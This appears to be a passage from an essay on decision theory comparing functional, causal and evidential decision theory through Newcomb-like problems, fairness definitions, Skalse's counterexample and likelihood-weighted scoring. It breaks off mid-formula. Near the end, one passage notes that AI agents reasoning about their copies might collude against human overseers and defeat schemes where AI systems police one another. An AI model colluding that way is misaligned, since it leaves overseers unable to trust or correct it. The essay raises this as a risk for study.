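Causal decision theorists argue that one-boxers had better options, and they often complain that Newcomb's predictor rigged the game. If it pays people for choosing badly, their winnings aren't evidence that they chose well. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this complaint to Gibbard and Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1981. Gibbard and Harper concluded from Newcomb's problem that irrational people get rich when someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for irrationality.

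In 1999 Joyce put the complaint into a dialogue about his version of the problem, with the psychologist and the bank account. Rachel, who follows CDT, accepts the $1,000, and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist doesn't pay people of her type, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. She admits she would like to be Irene's type, but says this is a wish for Irene's options and doesn't mean that Irene chose well.

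In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell says that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would most like to have Irene's disposition until the psychologist has paid, and then take the $1,000 as well. Chappell adds some cases in which irrationality clearly benefits you. A demon might scan your brain and torture you if you were more than minimally rational, or someone might reward you for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument, though the reward wouldn't make the argument any better.

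Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, like their predictor who pays only the followers of alphabetical decision theory. We can dismiss those winnings because we already know from many other choices that choosing alphabetically is foolish. They think we can dismiss EDT's successes in the same way because of the smoking lesion, where its followers give up smoking although smoking does them no harm. But this explanation is not enough by itself to reject a new theory, because the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational.

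They also deny that the two predictors are alike. The predictor in the alphabet case looks at how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. In the reference entry *fair problem class*, behaviour includes policies as well as choices.

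We can write the condition on behaviour more exactly. Let π(A) be agent A's policy in the problem. It covers everything A might observe there, and includes the probabilities if A chooses at random. Let V(A) be A's expected payoff. The problem is fair if, for every pair of agents A and B:

if π(A) = π(B), then V(A) = V(B)

To show that a problem is unfair, we need only find two agents who would behave identically in it but can expect different payoffs.

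Suppose a predictor scans people's brains and puts $1,000,000 in a box for those who follow CDT and nothing in it for anyone else. Their only option is to open the box. Another predictor does the same for followers of FDT. The table compares these two games with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is 99% accurate. It includes two people who follow no theory, one who takes a single box out of habit and one who habitually takes everything on offer.

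| | Follows FDT | One box from habit | Follows CDT | Both boxes from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for CDT | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Prize for FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In each prize game, all four people do the same thing but only one gets the million, so both games are unfair. In Newcomb's problem, the two people who take one box can expect the same amount as each other, and so can the two who take both, so the problem is fair.

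A problem can be unfair even when the agent has a real choice. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the pseudonymous writer drnickbone describes a version of Newcomb's problem called Discrimination. The closed box is empty for anyone who follows timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, and holds $1 million for everyone else. If a follower of TDT and a follower of CDT each took both boxes, the TDT follower would get $1,000 and the CDT follower $1,001,000.

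In a footnote to his original version of Newcomb's problem, Nozick said that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone whose coin lands on "one box" then gets nothing, while someone who chose the same box deliberately gets the million. The problem counts as fair only because the condition above treats the coin-tosser's probabilities as part of their policy.

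Bomb is fair too, because the condition lets payoffs depend on what agents would do in the problem they face. Payoffs that depend on what they would do in a different problem are unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They exclude this case because it penalises people in one problem for how they would choose in another, which could happen to followers of any theory. A game could just as easily fine CDT's followers for a choice they would make in another problem, even if everyone agrees that the choice is sensible.

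They conclude that no theory can do best in every possible problem, but that FDT may match or beat all its rivals in the fair ones. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

### Objections to the restriction

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that this argument is weak because Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems or say why it is interesting. The condition above is precise enough to classify most of the standard cases. The class is also interesting because some problems outside it can't teach us anything about how to choose. When the brain scanner pays only followers of CDT, a follower of FDT can't win the money whatever they choose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, anyone who predictably takes one box can expect the million.

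MacAskill's other point is harder to answer. He argues that it begs the question to say FDT does best in the classic cases, because CDT's supporters believe that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected utility. We can use a definition of fairness to choose the test problems, but not to decide how to score the answers.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes, and the predictor supplies the million only if it expects the agent to take one box. Schwarz says that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, yet almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. The problem is fair by the definition above, but someone who thought the millionaires irrational will still think so after learning that it is fair.

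Chappell makes a similar point with a story adapted from Derek Parfit. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out any threat he makes, even if doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him just as visibly disposed to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone. Later, a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks the disposition was worth acquiring but acting on it was disastrously foolish.

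A commenter replies that Chappell's examples are irrelevant to theories like TDT because they punish people for a "ritual of cognition" and not for anything they would do. The objection applies to the demon who tortures rational people, but not to Tom, who responds only to how Joe would react to a threat. Joe's problem is therefore fair, and his last choice still looks foolish to many people.

Some defenders of CDT accept that only fair problems count but deny that Newcomb's problem is fair. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option. Since "useful" is a causal term, the predictor therefore targets people who choose by causal expected utility. The commenter contrasts Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma, which everyone can agree is fair.

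The predictor in Newcomb's problem penalises everyone who would take both boxes, the causally best option, whether they would do so out of greed, by misreading the rules, or because they follow CDT. To exclude the problem as unfair, the two-boxer needs a stricter definition of fairness, on which payoffs may depend only on what agents actually do and not on predictions of what they will do. No theory can beat CDT on problems that meet this definition, provided the agents understand them, because a disposition to act can then affect the payoff only through the act itself.

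The stricter definition would classify even an ordinary job interview as unfair, because an employer who hires only people she expects to work hard is acting on a prediction. Every problem that is fair on the stricter definition is also fair on Yudkowsky and Soares's, so they can say that FDT succeeds in a larger class of problems. But this will persuade only people who already think that FDT chooses correctly in the additional problems, which include Newcomb's. Another commenter suggests that supporters of each theory would naturally define fairness by the kind of dependence their theory uses. EDT's supporters would require outcomes to depend on the choice evidentially, CDT's causally and FDT's logically. Each group could then claim that its theory does best on fair problems.

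Bargaining raises a different difficulty. Suppose one player demands a share of $10, and the other either accepts the remainder or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. If the first player is replaced by a rock with "$9" painted on it, the demand is always $9. An agent that reasons as FDT recommends will accept the remaining $1, because refusing won't change the number on the rock. But if a person demands $9 because they have worked out that the agent would give in, the agent has a reason to refuse often enough to make the demand unprofitable. The demand pays less on average than the $5 from an even split if the agent accepts with probability below 5/9, since 9 × 5/9 = 5.

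The person and the rock have the same policy of demanding $9, but the rock gets $9 and the person can expect less than $5. So bargaining with an FDT-like agent is an unfair problem. Critics conclude that being "best on fair problems" means little, because FDT's designers wanted a theory for agents that reason about one another, and any such agent might eventually have to bargain with a follower of FDT.

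Defenders reply that nobody could exploit such an agent by sending a rock to make demands for them, because the agent would recognise that someone had made the rock to extract $9 and would treat the demand as coming from its maker. A designer would therefore still do better to build an agent that follows FDT than to build a rock. This may well be right, but it defends FDT by its results in an unfair problem, and the restriction to fair problems was supposed to make such a defence unnecessary.

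### Skalse's counterexample to every theory

FDT might not do best on fair problems even if everyone agreed on how to define them. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to construct a problem in which a given theory, XDT, loses to some rival. An agent may take either an open box containing $1,000 or a closed box, but not both. Whoever sets up the problem first works out whether XDT permits taking the closed box in this situation. If it does, the closed box is left empty. Otherwise it holds $2,000. The agent knows all of this.

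Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. That leaves three possibilities:

| XDT permits | Closed box holds | XDT's followers get | The better box pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the open box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the closed box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In each of the top two rows, a rival theory that recommends the opposite of XDT in this problem earns its followers exactly $1,000 more. In the bottom row, the rival recommends the open box, and a follower of XDT who takes the closed box with probability p earns $1,000p less on average. Some followers might always take the open box and lose nothing, but XDT doesn't require them to. Adding a rule to XDT for which box to take here creates a new theory, and the recipe produces a new problem for it. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities,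 the person setting up the problem can account for those too.

FDT falls in the top row. Its followers take the open box and get $1,000, because the closed box would be empty if their algorithm chose it. Anyone who takes the closed box gets $2,000.

Skalse's problem looks fair. Whoever fills the box doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows, and any two agents who take the same box get the same amount. The agent can also win, since the better option is available. In some respects the problem is fairer than Newcomb's. It only requires someone to compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT, and not to predict the agent. And because the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, losers can't say, as Rachel does, that the winners had better options. The problem also meets the stricter definition of fairness that two-boxers might prefer.

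It also raises a difficulty for Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that an agent who is certain of the payoffs should take the best one. An agent who knows what XDT permits can work out what is in the closed box. In every row of the table, XDT permits an option that pays $1,000 less than the alternative. So any theory that always permits at least one option will violate the principle in its own version of the problem, if its followers know what it permits. A defender of the principle might answer that agents can't know what the theory permits until they have finished deliberating, so they are never certain of the payoffs while choosing.

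One way to escape Skalse's conclusion is to call the problem unfair after all. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated something like this in a footnote, where they imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They think this game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, although it passes the test of treating agents alike when they behave alike. They would rather compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, or whether one always exists.

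The counterpart is easy to find in Skalse's case because the recipe produces one for each theory. No theory's followers can get more than $1,000 in the problem built from that theory, and FDT's followers get exactly $1,000, so no theory beats FDT on this comparison. But we still have to decide which problems need a counterpart. A rule against any set-up that refers to a particular theory would be hard to apply, because a machine might carry out an equivalent calculation without mentioning the theory.

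Skalse considers two other responses, one of which is that followers of XDT and its rival don't face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two situations might be the same. They are physically equivalent if the available acts have the same consequences and the outcomes have the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Agents who know which theory they follow will expect to act differently, and so will assign different probabilities to the contents of the closed box given each act. Their situations are then physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If facing the same problem requires epistemic equivalence, nobody has outperformed XDT at the same problem.

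This response would also rule out some familiar comparisons. If a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT each know their own theory, each can predict what they will do in Newcomb's problem and infer what the closed box probably holds. They too would then be facing different problems, so the one-boxer's greater wealth would no longer be evidence about the theories. The comparison might stand if they couldn't predict their own choices, so whether Newcomb's problem could be used to compare two theories would depend on how well their followers knew themselves. Skalse thinks some people will find this undesirable. Losing such comparisons would be especially damaging for Yudkowsky and Soares, since their main argument for FDT is that its followers do better in the same problems.

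The other response is that XDT's followers are right to take the open box, even though it pays less. If XDT recommended the closed box, they would get nothing, so $1,000 is the best result any recommendation could have given them. Skalse finds this reasonable, but notes that followers of the rival theory are surely not wrong to take the closed box and collect $2,000. The same choice in the same situation would therefore be rational for some people and irrational for others, depending on the theory they follow. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two groups face different problems.

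A supporter of FDT who gives this answer also sounds much like Rachel, who said that $1,000 was the most she could get, given the type of person she was. The supporter says that FDT's followers got the most they could, given the theory they follow. Rachel would add that her excuse is better, because the psychologist hadn't paid the million into her account, whereas the $2,000 was in the closed box and FDT's followers left it there.

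Skalse's result refutes the claim that some theory does at least as well as every rival in every problem that passes the test, but it doesn't show that all theories are equally good. The rival that outperforms XDT in the problem where XDT loses will itself be outperformed in another problem, and it might perform terribly everywhere else.

### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

Skalse's problem looks fair because payoffs depend only on what agents do in it. In Newcomb's Revenge, the payoff depends on what an agent would do in a different problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* credits the case to Bentham's Bulldog, who uses it against the claim that FDT's followers get the most utility. A predictor offers the agent a closed box and an optional $1,000. It has simulated the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the simulated agent took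 both boxes there. The agent might as well take the $1,000, since that choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box.

The essay answers with a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology. Everything is the same, except that the predictor supplies the million only if the simulated agent took one box. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
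| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the Apology, a follower of FDT gets $1,000 more than in Newcomb's problem, because taking the extra money doesn't count against them.

Someone who wants to exclude both cases can say that they penalise or reward agents for behaviour outside the problem at hand. But it isn't obvious where the problem at hand ends. If we treat the question put to the simulated agent as part of Newcomb's Revenge, the agent's policy covers two choices, and the payoff depends on nothing else:

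| | Simulated agent takes one box | Simulated agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent leaves the $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Described this way, the problem is fair, but FDT no longer loses in it. If the agent knows the whole arrangement, including in the simulation, FDT recommends taking both boxes when the question looks like Newcomb's problem and taking the $1,000 when it looks like the Revenge. FDT's followers then collect $1,001,000, as much as CDT's followers do. They lose only if the simulated agent wrongly believes that it is facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem for real.

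The essay therefore adds the condition that a problem is fair only if agents know everything about the set-up in advance, including what kinds of simulation they might be in. Without some such condition, it argues, deception could make any theory lose. For example, when an agent is misled about which option pays $10, "Bad Decision Theory" wins because it always picks the opposite of what CDT recommends. How to weight such cases and their mirror images is a separate question from whether they are fair.

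### What a simulated agent may know

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* finds it natural that the real agent should know everything relevant, but sees no reason why the simulated agent should. The predictor wants to learn what the agent would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knows that its answer will decide a payment in Newcomb's Revenge, it will take that payment into account, and the predictor will learn little about the agent's behavior in the ordinary problem.

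The essay's author replies that simulated agents don't learn that they are simulated. Like the real agents, they know only that they might be. Both need a correct estimate of which simulations exist. The commenter objects that to answer differently when the real agent faces the Revenge, the simulated agent would need to know that this was likely. But an agent that seems to be facing Newcomb's problem, and knows that the real agent is facing the Revenge, can infer that it is the simulation.

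A calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose an agent seems to be facing Newcomb's problem. Let w be its probability that the real problem is the Revenge and that the present question belongs to the predictor's simulation. Otherwise the problem is the ordinary one. A policy of taking one box gains $999,000 if the problem is ordinary and loses $1,000,000 if it is the Revenge, so FDT recommends one box only if:

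999,000(1 − w) > 1,000,000w

This holds when w is below about 49.98%. The threshold can be much lower when the stakes differ. The author imagines a "Mini Newcomb" problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a "Bloody Revenge" problem with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion that depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. Taking one box in Mini Newcomb earns an extra $999, but taking both earns an extra $1 billion if the Revenge is real. FDT recommends taking both boxes once the probability of the Revenge exceeds about one in a million.

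The author concludes that if predictors may use answers from one problem to decide payments in another, no theory has a fixed answer to Mini Newcomb until we specify which problems the agent might face and how likely each is. The commenter accepts this but doubts that such problems should influence our choice of theory, because people are unlikely to face them. AI systems might, but the commenter sees no reason for an AI to assume that its estimate of the possible problems is accurate.

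The no-deception condition has another consequence, which a different commenter points out. If agents can't tell whether they are real or simulated, CDT may also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Let s be the agent's probability that it is in the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money. If it is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real closed box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. CDT then favours one box when:

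1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

That is true whenever s is above 1 in 1,001. So for agents who care about their real counterparts, the condition that protects FDT from Newcomb's Revenge also removes its advantage over CDT in Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor predicts by running a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality. The theories would still disagree if the agent cared only about itself, or if the predictor reasoned about the agent's algorithm without simulating anyone who might wonder whether they were real.

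## The view that cases count in proportion to their likelihood

The commenter who doubted that Newcomb's Revenge should influence anyone's choice of theory did so because people are unlikely to face it. A philosopher who accepts that reason doesn't need to define a theory's scope. Every scenario then counts, but an unlikely one counts for very little.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a way to do this. We give each problem a weight, multiply it by what a theory's followers earn there, and add up the results:

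Score(T) = Σ w(i) × V(T, i)

Here T is a decision theory, V(T, i) is the average payoff to its followers in problem i, and w(i) is that problem's weight. The weights add up to 1. The essay presents the score as another way of thinking about Bayesian priors, so we can naturally read a problem's weight as the probability that the agent will face it.

### Why the problems need weights

If every possible problem counted equally, which might seem more impartial, no theory could beat another. For example, imagine that forecasters see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. One always guesses that the second digit will repeat, and another always guesses that it will change. Each is right about four of the eight possible strings, and so is a forecaster with any other rule. One forecaster can beat the others only if some strings are more likely. Results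 of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

The same thing happens to decision theories if a problem can reward agents for anything about them, including the theory they follow. Swapping the payoffs for followers of CDT and FDT in any such problem produces another possible problem, so whatever one theory gains in the original, the other gains in the swapped version. The essay's author concludes that anyone who faces a no-free-lunch theorem needs a prior.

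### A worked example

Newcomb's Revenge pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Newcomb's Apology pays it to agents who would take one. Let n, r and a be the weights of Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology. With a perfect predictor and the payoffs given earlier, the scores are:

FDT: 1,000,000n + 1,000r + 1,001,000a

CDT: 1,000n + 1,001,000r + 1,000a

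Subtracting the second line from the first gives FDT's lead:

999,000n + 1,000,000(a − r)

If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they cancel, and FDT leads by $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. CDT leads if the weight of the Revenge exceeds that of the Apology by more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

| Weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge, Apology | FDT's score | CDT's score |
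|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | $750,500 | $251,000 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | $400,800 | $601,000 |

CDT's lead in the bottom two rows depends on FDT's followers not knowing the weights. If they knew that the Revenge was likely enough, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they would earn exactly what CDT's followers earn. So on these three problems, FDT's followers fall behind only when they are wrong about which problems are common, which means the score partly measures how well agents know their world.

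### Who sets the weights

The essay's author regards the Revenge and the Apology as symmetrical, and so gives them equal weight. The author compares them to two absurd hypotheses: that other people are secretly puppets of beings who enjoy torture, and that they are puppets of beings who hate it. Nobody has any evidence for either, so neither should affect how we treat people.

Treating a case and its mirror image as equally likely is reasonable when we know nothing that favours one over the other. But being able to describe a mirror image doesn't make it equally likely. Some shops refund dissatisfied customers, and we can imagine shops that charge them extra, but we expect to find fewer of those. Predictors also have purposes. Employers have an obvious reason to reward people they expect to be honest, and few have a reason to reward expected dishonesty. That asymmetry helps functional decision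 theory (FDT), but in a society that persecuted FDT's followers, the asymmetry would favour causal decision theory.

Newcomb's problem also has a mirror image, but it doesn't cancel FDT's lead in the original. In the mirror image, the predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to take both boxes. FDT's followers would see that the rules have changed and take both boxes. Followers of the other theory would also take both, so each agent would collect $1,001,000.

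How much a problem adds to the score depends on its stakes as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-million chance of facing a problem worth $1 billion contributes as much as the certainty of facing one worth $1,000. Anyone who wants to ignore improbable cases therefore has to limit the stakes as well.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a score that does both without anyone having to estimate how common each problem is. They consider every environment that a computer could run, including those that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do, and keep those in which the agent's total reward always lies between −1 and 1. Their score for an agent π is:

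Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The formula is adapted from an earlier measure of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, they preferred weights based on simplicity to equal weights.

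But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Alexander and colleagues prove one of their results by choosing a language that gives almost all the weight to a single environment. They call that choice unreasonable, but their formula doesn't determine which languages are reasonable. Simplicity is also a poor guide to which environments people will encounter. A short program can predict an agent perfectly if it can run the agent, yet no human has ever faced a perfect predictor.

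If nobody can justify the weights, we might do without them and judge agents by their worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built agents that do something similar. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result under the least favourable of them. In one test, agents repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. That machine sometimes cost the player 1,000 units in a "risky" world but never in a "safe" one. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from what an agent that knew which world it was in could expect to earn.

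| Agent | Median regret when 99% of worlds are risky | Median regret when 1% of worlds are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the correct probability of risk | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian who thinks 1% of worlds are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

Using the wrong weights was disastrous in the risky worlds, but refusing to assign any led to worse results in the safe ones. Comparing worst cases wouldn't distinguish the theories in the three versions of Newcomb's problem, because followers of either theory get $1,000 at worst.

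### A rare case that has happened

Even if every case is weighted correctly, a score that ranks theories doesn't tell an agent which act to choose. The predictor in Bomb errs so rarely that the agent who burns to death barely lowers FDT's score. But an agent who can see the bomb already knows that the unlikely event has happened, and how unlikely it was beforehand doesn't help in deciding which box to take.

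Rare mistakes still lower a theory's score slightly. Someone who lives in a desert and never carries an umbrella is right almost every day. The rule "carry an umbrella only when it is raining" does slightly better, because it corrects the mistake on rainy days without changing what the person does on dry days. In general, if we can correct a theory's mistake without making it do worse elsewhere, the corrected theory scores higher, however rare the mistake was.

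In Bomb, correcting the theory so that it recommends Right costs the agent $100 in nearly every encounter, so the uncorrected theory scores higher unless the agent puts an enormous value on its life. Someone who finds it irrational to take Left will conclude that a theory can score higher and still recommend an irrational choice.

Whether we can excuse a theory's failure in a case because the case is rare therefore depends on what we want from the theory. Barnett makes this point in a footnote to the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. If we are asking which theory to program into an AI, we can legitimately dismiss a problem because the AI would never face it in practice. We can't defend a theory of ideal rationality that way. The rest of the case for weighting by likelihood is about design, which requires knowing which problems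 agents actually face.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The author of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem is contrived with Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if he expects to be paid. Suppose the price is $1,000 and the traveller values survival at V dollars. Let q be the driver's accuracy, the same for people who would pay and people who wouldn't. The expected payoffs are:

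Pay on arrival: q × (V − 1,000)

Keep the money: (1 − q) × V

If V is $1 million, paying is the better policy whenever q is above about 0.50025, so the driver has to predict only slightly better than chance.

A traveller who follows CDT keeps the money, because paying in town can't cause a rescue that has already happened. One who follows EDT also keeps it, because the traveller already knows that the driver stopped. One who follows FDT pays if the driver's forecast depends on the output of the traveller's algorithm.

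One commenter on the essay objects that a human driver isn't running anything like the traveller's algorithm when he forecasts whether they will pay. He is looking at the traveller's face, which may be a good guide. The essay's author replies that one human being is probably a good predictor of another who is trying to follow FDT, but the commenter answers that the accuracy of the prediction is irrelevant.

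The commenter then tentatively suggests a solution. The driver may be reading the traveller's belief about what they will do in town. If the traveller formed that belief by working out what their algorithm would return there, a different output would have led to a different belief and a different facial expression. The driver's forecast could then depend on the algorithm even though the driver never runs it. If the belief came from somewhere else, such as a comforting self-image, FDT would give the traveller no reason to pay.

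This solution has an awkward consequence, because FDT recommends the cheapest way out of the desert, whether or not it involves being trustworthy. In a version where the ride costs $100, a follower of FDT would spend $50 on a temporary false belief that they were going to pay, since they would get the ride and save $50.

### Predictions in everyday life

In the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares claims that problems like Newcomb's are the norm rather than edge cases. He argues that people constantly read one another's intentions from faces, posture and tone of voice, which nobody fully controls. When they act on what they read, they do roughly what Newcomb's predictor does, though less accurately.

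One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000. One who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and also loses $10 in embarrassment if they try to act boldly. Candidates look confident beforehand if they are going to be bold, and shy if they are going to be timid. Once the interviewer has formed a first impression, being timid can't hurt and may save $10, so a follower of CDT will be timid. But a candidate who expects to reason this way will look shy when they walk in.

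The example depends on why candidates look shy. Suppose a fear of ridicule makes people both look shy and act timidly. Resolving to be bold won't remove the fear, so it won't improve the first impression either. The case then has the structure of the smoking lesion, and acting timidly doesn't make the first impression any worse. Soares himself describes a similar case, in which a fortune teller can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. Surgery to improve your palm would be a waste of money, because the palm reveals your destiny without controlling it. To count everyday cases in FDT's favour, we would have to know how often people's faces only reveal a trait such as fear, and how often their faces depend on what they are going to do.

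Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) considers what kind of predictor someone could really build. He is answering philosophers such as Ahmed, who wrote that the situation in Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, for instance by education and blood pressure, and predicts from records of what people in each category chose before.

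The participants must not be able to make the predictor's forecast themselves. In a story that Neal criticises, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the closed box is empty. She then learns nothing new about the box from her choice, and EDT no longer favours leaving the $1,000 behind.

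Neal thinks that people facing a predictor of this kind should take both boxes, and he supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for everyone, filling all the closed boxes if most people would take one box and leaving them all empty otherwise. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, and you think these equally likely. If you take one box and regard yourself as typical, the probability that the share is 70% becomes:

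(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

By the same reasoning, the probability falls to 0.3 if you take both. EDT therefore values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000. Yet your choice is only one among many and doesn't affect what the majority would do. Neal argues that voting in a large election and the prisoner's dilemma are more like this case than like the original problem.

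FDT would also favour both boxes here, so its followers would earn the same as CDT's, unless so many other people ran your algorithm that its output could change the majority. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, in which case CDT can also favour one box, because the agent may be the simulation. If he is right, FDT and CDT differ in fewer cases with realistic predictors than Soares's argument suggests. Neal's own scenarios would add little to any theory's score, since he thinks practical, ethical and financial obstacles will probably prevent anyone from staging them.

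People also have other ways of handling cases like the hitchhiker's. A traveller who expects the driver to tell everyone about an unpaid debt has an ordinary causal reason to pay, and so does one who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt. Soares accepts that reputation and a sense of honour are usually enough. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that people vote because they value taking part and being seen to do so. Another commenter thinks that people obviously behave more as FDT recommends than as CDT or EDT does. But people with these ordinary motives would behave the same way, so we can't tell from their behaviour which theory they follow.

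The score V(T, i) therefore depends on what agents value as well as on their theory. Followers of CDT who care about keeping their word may do as well as followers of FDT in the desert case. The theories' results differ more clearly when agents lack such values or when honour and reputation play no role.

### Agents that others can copy and inspect

Soares describes such a situation, a version of the prisoner's dilemma he calls the token trade. Two players in separate rooms each hold a token worth $100 to them and $200 to the other player. Each decides whether to give it away.

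| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | $200 | $0 |
| Keep | $300 | $100 |

Keeping the token earns $100 more whatever the other player does, so followers of CDT keep it, even when the other player is an exact copy certain to make the same choice. Two copies that follow CDT get $100 each, while two that follow FDT get $200 each.

A person will never play against an exact copy, so this problem has a weight of about zero for people, but its weight could be considerable for software. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights. They expect that such systems may often face situations that philosophers invented as thought experiments. Barnett also thinks that copies and predictors matter mainly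 for AI, although the same considerations apply to humans in principle. A scenario can therefore be outside the scope of a theory meant for people but within the scope of one meant for software.

But someone who can read an agent's code can also find out which theory it follows. They could then reward or punish the agent for that alone, or use Skalse's method to build a problem in which it is bound to lose. Such problems are unfair or disputed, but anyone who weights cases by likelihood has to count them when they become likely. Inspection could therefore add weight both to the cases in which FDT does well and to those its defenders exclude.

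An agent with a high score may also harm everyone else. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals for keeping AI systems honest by having several of them police one another. These proposals rely on the systems not cooperating among themselves. Agents that reasoned about their copies as FDT recommends might collude against their human overseers, and this would count as a success in the scoring.

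### Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers have started to put artificial agents in such situations. Early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma settled on the actions with the highest expected utility. Aryal and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2021 result by James Bell and others. Learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on a policy that looks best to an agent already following it, which may not be the one that earns the most reward.

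Alexander and colleagues built an environment called Tempting Button, in which standard learners do badly. On a quarter of the turns, the agent sees a button and gains 1 point for pressing it or loses 1 for not pressing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were one. The agent loses 1 point if the simulated agent presses the button and gains 1 if it doesn't. Always pressing the button earns an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, and never pressing it earns +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four widely used learning programs averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. They had no way to discover that their losses on turns without a button came from what they would have done on turns with one. The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the payoffs depend only on the agent's policy.

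Aryal and colleagues also tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy. The predictor forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's expected payoff is:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

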